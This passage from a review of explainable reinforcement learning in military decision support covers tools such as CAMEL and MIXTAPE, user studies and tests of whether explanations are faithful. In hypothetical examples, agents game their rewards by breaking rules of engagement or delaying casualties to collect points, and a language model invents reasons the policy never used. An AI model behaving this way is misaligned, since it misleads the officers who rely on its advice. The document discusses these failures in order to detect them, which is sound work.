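The next version lets the operator state a priority, such as attacking as quickly as possible or keeping losses low, and change it partway through a battle. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, gave each priority its own reward and trained the network on changing combinations of these rewards. Training took a billion simulated steps over seven days. The same network moved its companies differently depending on the priority, and keeping losses low was the better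 strategy in most cases.

An officer can use this to question a plan. If the network attacks from the left when speed is the priority but goes around the forest when avoiding losses is, the left route is probably faster and more dangerous. To make such comparisons easier, the team's software runs a scenario many times under different priorities and combines the results. Möbius and colleagues report that this greatly improved people's understanding of the network's strategies and exposed weaknesses in the simulation, but they give no measurements of the improvement.

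A priority in the reward is only an incentive. If the network loses 10 points each time it breaks a rule of engagement but gains 15 by breaking it, it will learn to break the rule. Möbius and colleagues note that fixed boundaries, such as areas where units may not go, especially need changes to the simulation itself. Their software already blocks some invalid orders, such as those to units that no longer exist. They describe the work as groundwork for future agents that follow doctrine, so it doesn't prove that the present network does.

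### Starting from current practice

Rempel and Cai advise developers to begin with policies close to current practice. One of their examples is the evacuation study by Robbins and colleagues, which divided the area into the same zones that medical planners already use. Officers could therefore read the policy in familiar terms, and it still performed better than sending the closest available unit.

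An incremental policy for the two helicopters might be "send the closest helicopter, unless the call is routine and that helicopter is the last one by the busy sector". Officers already use the first part every day, so they need an explanation only of the exception. If the aid agrees with current practice on 85 of 100 calls, only the other 15 recommendations need explaining. Unlike the participants in Narayanan and colleagues' study, the officers already know the baseline policy. If the exception works badly, the unit can drop it and go back to the old rule.

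However, a policy that stays close to doctrine may miss the new tactics that attract armed forces to reinforcement learning. Pierron and Lahire describe how a program that trains against copies of itself can develop complex strategies without anyone designing an opponent for it. A NATO paper, *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, values the "creative solutions" that teams of learning agents produce. When Möbius and colleagues first trained their network on scripted examples, it learned faster at the start but then stuck to certain behaviours. They also warn that specifying the desired behaviour too finely in the reward will prevent the agent from finding new strategies.

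The objection is strongest in wargaming and long-term planning, where a strange tactic can fail in a simulator without hurting anyone. It is much weaker for an officer who has three minutes to approve a dispatch and no chance to test a new tactic first. Möbius and colleagues themselves preferred a strategy that would transfer to real life to the one that was best in the simulation.

Developers can also measure how much performance is lost by staying close to doctrine. Suppose current practice scores 80 points in the simulator, an incremental policy scores 92 and an unrestricted one scores 100. The incremental policy then gains 12 of the 20 points that learning could add. Some of the other 8 may come from exploiting the simulator, so the real loss could be smaller. But if the unrestricted policy scored 200, it would be hard to justify insisting on the incremental one without first finding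 out why the gap was so large.

Analysts could use an unrestricted policy to search for new tactics in the simulator while duty officers use an incremental one. If the unrestricted policy keeps a helicopter airborne between two sectors, for example, planners could study why that works, try it in an exercise and add it to the incremental policy as another written exception. This is slower than following the unrestricted policy directly, and an enemy might adapt in the meantime, but somebody would be able to explain the tactic by the time it reached a duty officer.

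## Explanation tools for military users, and what tests with people show

Developers have built several tools that show military users how a trained agent behaves and, in some cases, why. Most are for studying simulated battles before or after an operation, when people have time to replay a decision and ask about it. The developers have published a lot about what users see on screen, but much less about whether the tools help them make better decisions.

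### CAMEL and the after-action review

DARPA's explainable AI programme aimed to produce explanations for a system's users as well as its developers. Charles River Analytics built CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) for the programme under a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* how CAMEL works and how they tested it.

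The user plays a small battle in StarCraft II, in which two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three alien creatures. The user can command both groups or hand one to a trained agent. The researchers thought the agent was too complex to explain in real time, so users study its decisions in an after-action review, the military practice of going back over an exercise to learn from it.

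The review screen has a replay of the battle and a timeline of the agent's actions. The user can select an action to see which facts led to it. For example, the agent attacked a certain square because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the marines' health. A separate chart shows how well the agent has been predicting its own performance.

These reasons come from a second model, separate from the agent, that learns how facts a player can name affect the agent's actions. The software uses this model to find changes that would have led to a different action, and there are usually many. Druce and colleagues compare the problem to explaining why some flowers died when neither the gardener nor the Queen of England watered them. Either could have saved the flowers, but people count only the gardener's failure as a reason. Similarly, H1 would be the better helicopter to send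 if the patient were an urgent case or if the enemy surrendered. Software has no general method for working out that the officer should hear about the patient rather than a surrender.

To test CAMEL, the researchers made the agent fail in about a third of the waves. Under one hidden rule, it walked towards the enemies without shooting if one of them was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with it again after studying the explanations. By the end they were better at judging when the agent would fail, and they scored more points. They often lured enemies out of the bottom left so that the agent would keep fighting.

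This was a good test because handing over the marines every time would have lost the players points. But the paper doesn't state how many people took part. Players also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the improvement, although the researchers found no evidence that players improved significantly without explanations. The hidden rules were also short enough to state in a sentence, which may not be true of a real policy's failures.

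The published test of CAMEL was on video game players. In a news item, its developer, Charles River Analytics, suggests that commanders could train with CAMEL to learn when to trust an AI, such as one that controls an unmanned ground vehicle. That use is plausible, but it goes beyond what the test showed.

### RELAX and MIXTAPE

Charles River Analytics' *New AI framework aims to bring explainability to autonomous decision-making* announces RELAX, a follow-up for the US Air Force under a $1.8 million contract. The team is writing an "explanation dictionary" of concepts that operators understand and using a causal model to connect those concepts to the agent's internal computations. For the dispatching policy, an officer might then read about "reserve" and "coverage" instead of 50 numbers.

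The company also plans to show which facts mattered most and what the agent predicts will happen next. A buyer should ask whether these forecasts come from the same computation as the recommendation.

JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025), from the electronic-warfare magazine JED, summarises a podcast interview with Jeff Druce, who leads the research. He said that explanations had improved people's understanding of an agent, helped them use it in the right situations and increased their trust, and that all three results were statistically significant. The article doesn't report how many people took part or how large the effects were, so these remain a developer's claims. The test it describes, with an agent that did well in some situations and badly in others, also sounds like the earlier CAMEL study, so the results may not be about RELAX.

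Kitware's *MIXTAPE* describes a tool for explaining the behavior of teams of agents. The software company developed it with Penn State University under an Army contract. Users can replay two simulated battles side by side in a web browser, with charts of the rewards for separate aims such as fighting the enemy and reaching an objective. Another display shows the policy as a set of modes, with arrows for the changes between them. A third groups agents by their neural network activity, which is meant to reveal when they coordinate.

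Kitware says that the reward charts track each part of the reward throughout a battle. If this means rewards the agents have already received, the charts leave out the future value that Juozapaitis and colleagues' bars include.

The company says that the diagrams of modes were particularly valuable for understanding why agents fail. It has released the core of MIXTAPE as open-source code, so other researchers can examine it. The company also says it uses controlled user studies to guide development and assess whether users' trust is appropriate, but it gives no results.

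### What the enemy might do

The NATO paper *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* presents Red Force Response, an assistant that Frazer-Nash Consultancy built for the British defence laboratory Dstl. The user describes the forces on both sides, and the program trains agents to play the enemy and find courses of action that the commander should prepare for. It doesn't recommend anything to the commander directly.

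In an air scenario, the trained enemy won 91% of simulated campaigns, compared with 27% when it followed a human-written plan. That comparison used only one human plan. In a coastal battle scenario, the enemy won 85% of the time against an attacker who followed a fixed plan, whereas a real commander would change the plan after noticing what the enemy was doing.

The user can replay a campaign or view a heat map of where each kind of enemy unit spent its time over many campaigns. In the air scenario, enemy fighters gathered in the southwest. The developers concluded that the fighters were protecting a ground station from air attack, because the enemy needed the station to receive satellite observations.

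The heat map shows only where the fighters went; people who knew the scenario and had watched the replays supplied the reason. Moll and Dorsch (2025), in *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning*, call such explanations "supportive" because users have to infer the agent's reasoning from what they see. A "constructive" explanation states the reasoning, as CAMEL's does. A planner who doubted the explanation about the ground station could test it by removing the satellite from the scenario and seeing whether the fighters still went southwest.

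The agents are trained with PPO, the method that Maathuis used for proportionality, so they choose actions directly instead of comparing values. In the coastal scenario, the best results came from adding a curiosity reward, which agents earn by reaching situations that another network failed to predict. This helps them discover unusual plans. But a real enemy isn't rewarded for novelty, so a planner would want to know whether a surprising move served the enemy's aims or only earned the curiosity reward.

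Training and evaluation took about 16 hours for the air scenario and 35 for the coastal one, so a staff could use the assistant to prepare for an operation but not to reconsider a plan within minutes. The developers say their displays help users understand very well the enemy's tactics and why they succeed, but they report no test with planners.

### Putting a policy's values into words

Officers may prefer a sentence to a chart. The safest way to produce one is to fill in a template, such as "H2 gives up 2 points on this patient and gains 4.5 on later ones." The sentence then contains only what was calculated, but a template can't be used to answer follow-up questions.

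A language model could answer one, but it could also add reasons of its own. Given the same numbers, it might write that H1 should stay behind because the enemy is massing near the busy sector. The policy has no information about enemy movements, even though the reason sounds sensible. Software can check that the numbers in a sentence match the policy's values. To check the reasons, developers could change the values so that the policy picks H1, then ask for a new explanation. If the language model now cites the same enemy build-up as a reason to send H1, that reason probably didn't come from the policy's values.

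The available examples use video instead of values. Kitware says of its own unfinished work that early experiments with LLaMA-VID, a model that describes videos, "show promise" for turning game footage into written accounts of what agents did. It hopes to generate after-action reviews automatically.

*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) also has a language model watch recorded StarCraft II battles. The model judges how well the trained team performed and how it might do on other maps, then picks the next training task, which should be new to the team but not too difficult. Its judgements guide training and aren't meant as explanations for a commander.

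A model that has only a video as input can't determine how close a decision was. Its output could describe H2 taking off while H1 stayed behind, and suggest that H1 was a reserve, but an officer could infer the same from the video. Video summaries might still save a lot of time for staff with hundreds of simulated battles to review.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

Researchers can test whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the agent, whether it makes them trust the agent more, and whether it helps them make better decisions. The results of these tests often differ, even within one study.

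Several of the best-documented studies measured two or three of them. Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars, which show the expected reward for each aim, and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that affect the agent's estimates. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an agent's actions through causes and effects. *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that answers those three questions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) tests an early version of Charles River's approach on Amidar, an old arcade game.

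| Study | Participants | Agent's task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 124 students with no AI training | Choosing which of four targets to attack | Predictions and descriptions of how the agent decides |
| Madumal and colleagues | 120 online workers in the US | Playing StarCraft II | Predictions, ratings of the explanations, trust |
| Mishra and colleagues | 10 computer science students | Driving a taxi on a small grid | Ratings, including trust, and time taken |
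| Druce and colleagues | 18 people | Playing Amidar | Trust, acceptance, predictions |

The students who tried PolicyExplainer compared it with an interface that gave its answers as text. All ten preferred PolicyExplainer, and they rated it much easier to understand. Some gave up on the text explanations because they were so long.

This shows that people dislike long, tangled text. It doesn't show that they understood the taxi any better, because each student decided when they had understood an explanation, and nobody checked whether they were right. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems.

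PolicyExplainer did help the students make sense of a robot that could carry two boxes but always fetched them one at a time. By asking questions, they could learn that the robot picked up a box only when it was carrying nothing. But a rule that people understand can still be a poor one, and here carrying both boxes at once would probably have saved a trip.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, gave participants explanations of a self-driving car's behaviour and tested what they had learned as well as what they liked. Participants rated text as significantly more usable than a decision tree, but those who had the tree were significantly better at predicting what the car would do. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports the same difference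 between what people found useful and what helped them.

A commander who picks an aid after a demonstration could therefore easily pick the wrong one. The text explanation might still be worth keeping if officers would never open the decision tree. One participant who disliked the tree suggested animating its rules over the video of the car, so a better display might make the tree, which is the more informative explanation, easier to use.

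### Predicting what the agent will do

Participants in Madumal and colleagues' study could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. The researchers drew a diagram of how nine facts about the game affect one another, and a program learned the size of each effect while the agent trained. If a participant asked why the agent didn't build barracks, the software would answer that building supply depots was more desirable because more depots would help it destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings.

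After five clips with explanations, participants watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. Those who had received causal explanations got about 5.5 of 8 right, significantly more than the 4.2 for those who had only watched the video. Those who had received more detailed causal explanations got about 5 right, which was not significantly better than video alone.

The people who predicted better did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, so their ratings did not reflect the improvement. In the self-driving car study, people rated the less useful explanation higher. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test.

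The causal approach also looks promising in newer work. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people who knew real-time strategy games answered more questions correctly when they could see a causal diagram of the agent's decisions. But Madumal and colleagues' method needs someone to supply the diagram, which is much easier for nine facts than for the 50 in the dispatching problem.

Anderson and colleagues found that an explanation can help people describe how an agent makes decisions without reliably helping them predict what it will do. Their agent had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted which object it would attack, then saw what it did, along with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions.

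Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The reward bars also exposed an error in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted large penalties for hitting friendly units even when it was about to attack an enemy, because it had learned its estimates while still taking random actions. Only eight participants noticed the error, and all of them had seen the reward bars.

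The predictions were much less encouraging. No group improved during the session, and the most useful explanation changed from one decision to the next. At the fourth decision, 77% of participants were wrong, many because they expected the agent to deal with a tank that was threatening a friendly unit. Most of those who were right had seen the reward bars. At the tenth decision, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because they needed the saliency maps to realise how much the agent's own health mattered.

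At three other decisions, participants who saw both explanations did worst and those who saw neither did best. One participant without explanations simply expected the agent to attack the weakest enemy, which was correct. Those with both explanations tried to consider everything and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people also predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves no better with saliency maps than with ordinary screenshots. These maps, which show what an agent responds to, may still help an analyst look for errors, but they seem a weak basis for predicting what the agent will do next.

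### Trusting the agent

The Amidar agent had mostly memorised good moves for familiar situations, although it appeared to dodge its enemies skilfully. When the researchers removed enemies or moved the player, the agent's score fell sharply. They therefore designed an interface to show when the agent could be trusted. One chart showed how far the current situation was from anything in the agent's training and how accurate its value estimates were. Other panels showed how well the agent would do in slightly altered versions of the game.

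The first measure would also be useful for a dispatching aid. The accuracy of the value estimates is less practical to measure, because the software had to play each game to the end to calculate it.

According to the paper's abstract, explanations significantly increased trust, but the results section describes the difference as not significant. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.32 with explanations and 2.6 without, with a p-value of 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which considers only an increase in trust. A two-sided test would give about 0.12.

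Acceptance rose significantly, from 2.67 to 4.02, but the questions were about the interface. For example, participants rated whether it helped them understand how the agent would perform in different conditions. Those without explanations had little reason to agree, because their interface only played the game.

Even a significant rise in trust would not clearly have been a success, because the agent coped badly with small changes and the people who saw the explanations were only slightly better at predicting its performance. They may have come to trust an unreliable agent more without learning when it fails. Charles River Analytics' *Explainable AI*, a page about the company's work in this field, nevertheless says that user studies demonstrate increased trust and better collaboration.

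In Madumal and colleagues' study, explanations improved participants' predictions but made no significant difference to their trust. The researchers suggest that people may need more experience with the agent, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent wasn't trustworthy, the participants were right not to trust it more.

### Deciding better

In a 2021 review of 25 studies of explainable reinforcement learning, Wells and Bednarz criticized the lack of user studies. Researchers have since run more. But Moll and Dorsch reviewed work from 2017 to 2025 for the journal *Human-Intelligent Systems Integration* and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

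Other measures can't stand in for this one. Suppose an aid chooses between two helicopters 100 times and is right 74 times. An officer accepts 60 of the good recommendations and 10 of the bad ones:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted (of 74) | 60 | 70 |
| Bad recommendations rejected (of 26) | 16 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 76 | 76 |

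With explanations, the officer accepts 90 recommendations instead of 70 and would probably report more trust in the aid. But the officer makes no more correct decisions than before, because the explanations make the bad recommendations more convincing too.

A well-known study outside the military and reinforcement learning had a similar result. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice helped, but adding explanations did not help further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

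In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) report five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze. Whether people relied too much on the AI also depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money they could earn.

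The two studies are compatible, because a marked path through a maze is easy to follow, while an argument about a test question is hard to check without working through the question. The explanation "send H1 instead if H2 would arrive more than 20 minutes later" is like the marked path, since the dispatching officer can check the delay with one call to H2's crew. "H2 is worth 5.5 points more for urgent casualties" gives the officer nothing to check, so it may only make the recommendation seem better founded.

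Of the tests of military tools, CAMEL's final test comes closest to providing evidence on decisions. Players had to decide when to use the agent, and their choices and scores improved. Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles also measured decisions but didn't involve a learned policy.

### From students to officers

None of these studies tested military officers, and some of the differences between officers and the participants probably matter a lot. The clearest difference is how much time they have. Anderson and colleagues' students had eight minutes for most decisions, and the group with the most information still ran out of time most often. Mishra and colleagues' students took an average of 40 to 60 seconds to understand one PolicyExplainer answer about a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. At that rate, an officer with three minutes would use all of it to read three to five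 explanations of a very simple problem.

Practice might reduce these times, because an officer could train with an aid for weeks, while the participants had minutes or hours. But the CAMEL researchers found that explanations alone were not enough to teach people quickly. An experimenter led each participant through a tutorial, and participants read explanations aloud and said what they thought each one meant. An earlier version of the study had limited success because the scenario was too complicated to explain in about an hour.

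Officers also know far more about their work than students know about an invented game. This should help them notice when an explanation leaves out something important, such as H1's maintenance. But experience can also mislead people about software. The players in the CAMEL study had spent 50 to 100 hours on StarCraft II. After the agent failed a few times, some of them called it terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human player would fail that way. An officer with 20 years of service might also reject an aid that fails strangely. Madumal and colleagues found no correlation between experience with StarCraft II and prediction scores, but their scenario differed from the standard game.

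The results about overload probably apply to officers more than the results about improvement do. If students with eight minutes do worse when they see more, officers under fire are unlikely to do better without a lot of training. The improvements came from studies with small problems, patient participants and no serious consequences, so they show only that explanations can help in favourable conditions.

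Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) study a setting closer to a commander's, in which a deep reinforcement learning agent advises a person who makes repeated decisions. A military version could use the dispatching problem. Officers would receive good and bad recommendations, some with explanations and some without, and have three minutes for each. The researchers would count how many good recommendations the officers accepted and how many bad ones they rejected. The organisers of the Air Force's DASH trials could add such a test without recruiting anyone.

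## When the explanation or the simulation is wrong

Two errors can mislead an officer who reads the reasons for a recommendation. The explanation may misstate how the policy chose, for example by citing the weather when the policy has no weather data. Or the explanation may be accurate while the policy is wrong about the war, because its simulator or reward was wrong. Comparing an explanation with the policy can expose a misstatement but not a bad simulator, because the policy learned its values from that simulator.

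### Explanations that misstate the policy

Saliency maps can easily lead people to make wrong claims about an agent, because the maps only highlight parts of the input and the viewer has to work out what they mean for the agent's behavior. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about learning agents that relied on such maps. Only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some of the others were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

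Atrey and colleagues then tested three plausible stories themselves. In the video game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. According to a popular story, trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel. The researchers moved the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel too. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as bright. Instead, it faded when the tunnel moved left and brightened when it moved right.

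In Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's own figure, so perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. When the researchers changed the displayed score in four ways, the agent's performance suffered to different degrees, often because it died early. But the score's brightness on the map followed nearly the same pattern as before, so the map looked much the same whether the agent was playing well or badly. The enemies' brightness had almost nothing to do with their distance, which contradicted the third story, that enemies light up when they come close.

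These tests covered one type of agent in two games, so they don't prove that every saliency map misleads. But they support the researchers' advice to use the maps to find hypotheses and then test those hypotheses in another way. Hypotheses from a map of the dispatching network's 50 inputs would also need testing. If the map highlighted H1's position, one officer might conclude that the aid was protecting the busy sector and another that it was avoiding a dangerous flight path.

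Developers who use an actor-critic method can also easily mistake the critic's values for the actor's reasons, even though the actor doesn't use them to choose actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical introduction, describes the critic as a "learned measuring instrument" and not a second agent. The critic's estimates can be quite inaccurate. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared critics' estimates with the true values in simulated movement tasks. In one task the estimates were off by about 50%, even though the critics fitted their training targets well. Marchesini and Amato (2023), in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, still found that value networks struggle to fit the actual return, and proposed a way to improve them.

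The inaccurate critics were still very useful in training. Ilyas and colleagues report that agents trained without one earned almost ten times less reward. Training needs only rough guidance, averaged over many steps, but an explanation of why H2 is better than H1 depends on the 2.5-point difference between their totals of 28.5 and 26. If the estimate for H2 alone were 10% too high, its true total would be about 25.9, and H1 would be the better choice. If both totals were 50% too high, H2 would still be ahead. A developer who wants to show the critic's values should therefore check the accuracy of the differences between actions as well as the values themselves.

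Values can mislead even when the policy does use them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes between explaining an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions, and argues that earlier work often confused the three. An earlier paper by the same team, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), found that Shapley values computed for a value function explain only its predictions. For example, ten casualties waiting in a third sector might add 10 points to H1's total and 10 to H2's. Shapley values would credit those casualties with much of H2's total, although they did not affect the choice between the helicopters.

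A surrogate tree can match the policy in every recorded case and still contain the wrong rule. If the busy sector was in the north throughout training, the network may have learned to keep a reserve helicopter wherever calls are frequent, while the tree learned to keep one in the north. When the fighting moves south, the network will move the helicopter, but the tree will still show it in the north.

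One remedy is to compare how the simplified model and the original respond to changes, as well as how often they agree. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) trains a simplified model to respond to interventions in much the same way as the original. The tree above would fail this test if somebody moved the simulated calls south. But the test only helps if the interventions include the change that later happens.

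### Testing an explanation against the policy

The most direct test of faithfulness is to change the fact the explanation cites and see whether the policy's advice changes as it should. Moving H1 to the quiet sector reverses the advice, so an explanation that cites H1's position passes. One that cited the rain would fail, because changing the weather would have no effect.

Testers can also use an explanation to predict what the policy will do in new situations. One plausible explanation of the invented helicopter policy is "H1 has to stay so that the busy sector has cover." This implies that the aid would send H1 if the sector already had plenty of other helicopters. The aid would still send H2, because the formula doesn't account for when a sector has enough cover. The explanation is therefore unfaithful, and an officer who believed it would wrongly expect the aid to send H1 once reinforcements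 arrived.

Both tests need care. Moving H1 changes both the frequency of calls near it and the time it takes to reach the patient, so the tester can't be sure which change reversed the advice. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. A tester could avoid it by leaving the helicopter in place and changing only the frequency of calls near it, if the policy takes that frequency as an input.

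A test can also give the policy an input that makes no sense, such as a helicopter in flight with no position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for faithfulness. The explanation must predict what happens when the input changes, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Without the second condition, the test may measure only how the network reacts to nonsense. The paper is about language models, but the same problem applies to a dispatching network.

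Explanations in plain English need stricter tests because they can sound right for reasons unrelated to how the decision was made. If a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, testers can alter the reasoning and check whether the decision changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares decisions made after the full reasoning with decisions made after a shortened version or neutral filler. If filler leads to the same decisions, the content of the reasoning didn't affect them. This test doesn't work for a language model that describes H2's selection afterwards, because the policy makes the selection before the text is written.

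Some developers check descriptions written afterwards by testing whether a second program can reconstruct the network's internal state from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that this is a weaker test than altering the state and watching what the network does. In an invented example, it rained in training whenever the busy sector was short of helicopters, so the sentence "it is raining in the north" might be enough to reconstruct the state. The policy could still ignore rain completely, and only a test that changed the rain would show this.

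*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three established tests and shows that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are easy to apply to helicopters. One measures how much support for the recommendation remains when only the cited fact is kept, and the other measures how much support disappears when only that fact is removed.

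Suppose a different dispatching policy adds 6 points to H2's score if there have been recent calls from the busy sector, if intelligence reports warn of an attack there, or both. It adds another 4 points if H2's crew is rested. Today all three facts are true, so H2 scores 10.

| Fact cited for sending H2 | Score with only this fact | Score without this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Recent calls | 6 | 10 |
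| Rested crew | 4 | 6 |

When the test keeps only the cited fact, recent calls are the better explanation because they support more of the score. When the test removes the cited fact, the rested crew is the better explanation. Recent calls then look irrelevant because the attack warning still provides the 6 points without them. Neither result is a mistake. An officer who wants to know what might reverse the advice should care more about the removal test, while an investigator who wants to know whether the advice had adequate grounds might prefer the test that keeps only the cited fact.

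Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, where the law and its purposes settle some of the choices but leave others open. A military buyer who asks for "faithful explanations" should likewise specify the test, or the developer can pick the one its product does best on.

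Stability is sometimes a useful further check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that without stability, several interpretations can fit the same behaviour, and that robust explanations should help to find the faithful ones. An explanation that switched from the sector to the crew when H2 moved by a hundred metres would be suspicious. But a stable explanation may still be wrong. The highlighted score in Amidar was so stable that it failed to show that the agent's play had collapsed.

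### Accurate reasons for bad advice

An explanation can pass all these tests and still lead the officer to send the wrong helicopter. The invented policy assigns 7 points to having a helicopter near the busy sector, and H2 is the better choice only if the true value is above about 4.2. If the fighting has moved and the true value is 3, sending H2 is worth 6 + 0.9 × (18 + 3) = 24.9 points, which is 1.1 less than the 26 points for sending H1.

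The officer's screen still shows "H2 gives up 2 points on this patient and gains 4.5 on later ones." The explanation is faithful because it describes exactly how the policy made its choice. But the real gain on later patients is now only 0.9 points. The sentence reads the same as it did when it was true, and a better display of the same numbers would only make the bad advice more convincing.

The officer can catch this error only by comparing an assumption with actual events. If the 7 came from a 70% chance of a call worth 10 points during each mission, the break-even chance is about 42%. An analyst could count the calls in the last 20 missions. A 70% chance implies about 14, and H2 stops being the better choice at around eight. If the log shows five, the analyst has good reason to distrust the recommendation. To make this check possible, the developers would have to record the 70% and show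 it to the staff.

The pace of the fighting matters in the same way. The next table assumes that the value of cover in both sectors is proportional to the number of calls.

| Calls compared with training | True later gain from sending H2 | True advantage of H2 over H1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 9 | +7 |
| The same | 4.5 | +2.5 |
| Half as many | 2.25 | +0.25 |
| A quarter as many | 1.1 | −0.9 |

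The policy's reported advantage is 2.5 in every row, but its gain over the closest-available rule almost disappears when calls fall by half, and the rule does better when calls fall to a quarter of their original rate. Jenkins's learned policy also lost most of its advantage when calls were rare, and Rempel and Cai list robustness to such shifts among the main topics for this kind of work in defence. Without retraining, a policy could do worse than the practice it replaced, but retraining it for the quieter period should at least bring it close to the simple rule.

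Choosing the highest total also makes the chosen option look better than it is. For example, H1 and H2 might both be worth 26 points, with each estimate equally likely to be 3 points too high or 3 too low. At least one estimate will be too high three times in four, and the policy will pick a helicopter whose estimate is too high. The chosen helicopter's estimate will therefore average 27.5 points. With ten equally good helicopters, the highest estimate would be 29 almost every time. A staff that chooses among hundreds of machine-made plans should expect part of the top plan's score to come from luck or a flaw in the simulator.

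### Wrong rewards and enemies who adapt

The reward can be wrong even if the simulator is right. For instance, designers might give 10 points for each urgent casualty that a helicopter picks up, because pickup times are easy to record. The policy could learn to collect a second casualty before flying the first to hospital. The first patient would arrive 25 minutes later than on a direct flight, but the screen would show "+10 for urgent casualties". The officer would probably conclude that urgent patients are better off.

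Splitting the reward by aim can't show that the reward omits hospital arrival, and a performance test can't either if it scores the policy on the same reward that trained it. Testers need to measure results that the reward leaves out, such as time to surgery or number of deaths, and someone with medical experience has to suggest them.

An enemy creates a harder problem because the policy's own behaviour can change the facts that made it right. The helicopter policy values cover in the quiet sector at only 2 points because there was little fighting there in training. That estimate may be correct at first, but after a few days the enemy may notice that a routine call elsewhere draws H2 away and start attacking the quiet sector each time H2 leaves. Once a helicopter there is worth more than about 4.8 points, H1 becomes the better choice.

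More training data from before the change would not have corrected this. Developers can train the policy against a simulated enemy that also learns, which should find some of these weaknesses, but a real enemy may find others. The policy could also vary its choices to be less predictable. The faithful explanation for some recommendations would then be that the software picked at random between two reasonable options. A commander might find that hard to accept and harder to defend to a patient's family.

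CSET also warns that deception can distort the data these systems use. A false report of casualties in the busy sector could keep H1 there, and an explanation that accurately cited the report would pass the false information on to the officer. The explanation could still help, because an intelligence officer might know that the report came from an unreliable source, and the recommendation alone would give nobody a reason to ask about it.

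### What uncertainty estimates and warnings add

A single estimate such as 7 doesn't show how reliable it is. Developers can train several copies of the policy on different simulated casualties and compare their estimates. If five copies estimate the value of cover at between 6.8 and 7.4, random variation in training probably didn't determine the advice. But all five were trained in the same simulator, so if it misrepresents the enemy, their estimates can be close together and still be wrong.

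Training the copies under different assumptions about the enemy is more informative. They might then value cover at 9, 7.5, 6, 3.5 and 2 points. The average is 5.6, so an officer with no further information should still send H2. But two of the five estimates favour H1, and the screen could show the assumption behind them, perhaps that the enemy is withdrawing, so that an officer who has just heard about a withdrawal would know which estimates to believe.

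Some parts of an explanation also deserve more confidence than others, and a group at the seminar that Baier and colleagues organised suggested giving confidence levels for different parts. In the dispatching case, the 2 points lost on this patient depend mostly on flight times, while the 4.5 points gained later depend on what an enemy does. CSET points out that some uncertainty about an enemy's next move will always remain, so a staff should be suspicious of a narrow range for the 4.5 points.

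The software can also compare current inputs with the policy's training data and warn the officer when they differ too much. CSET finds that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, so this warning is valuable, and it takes only a second to read.

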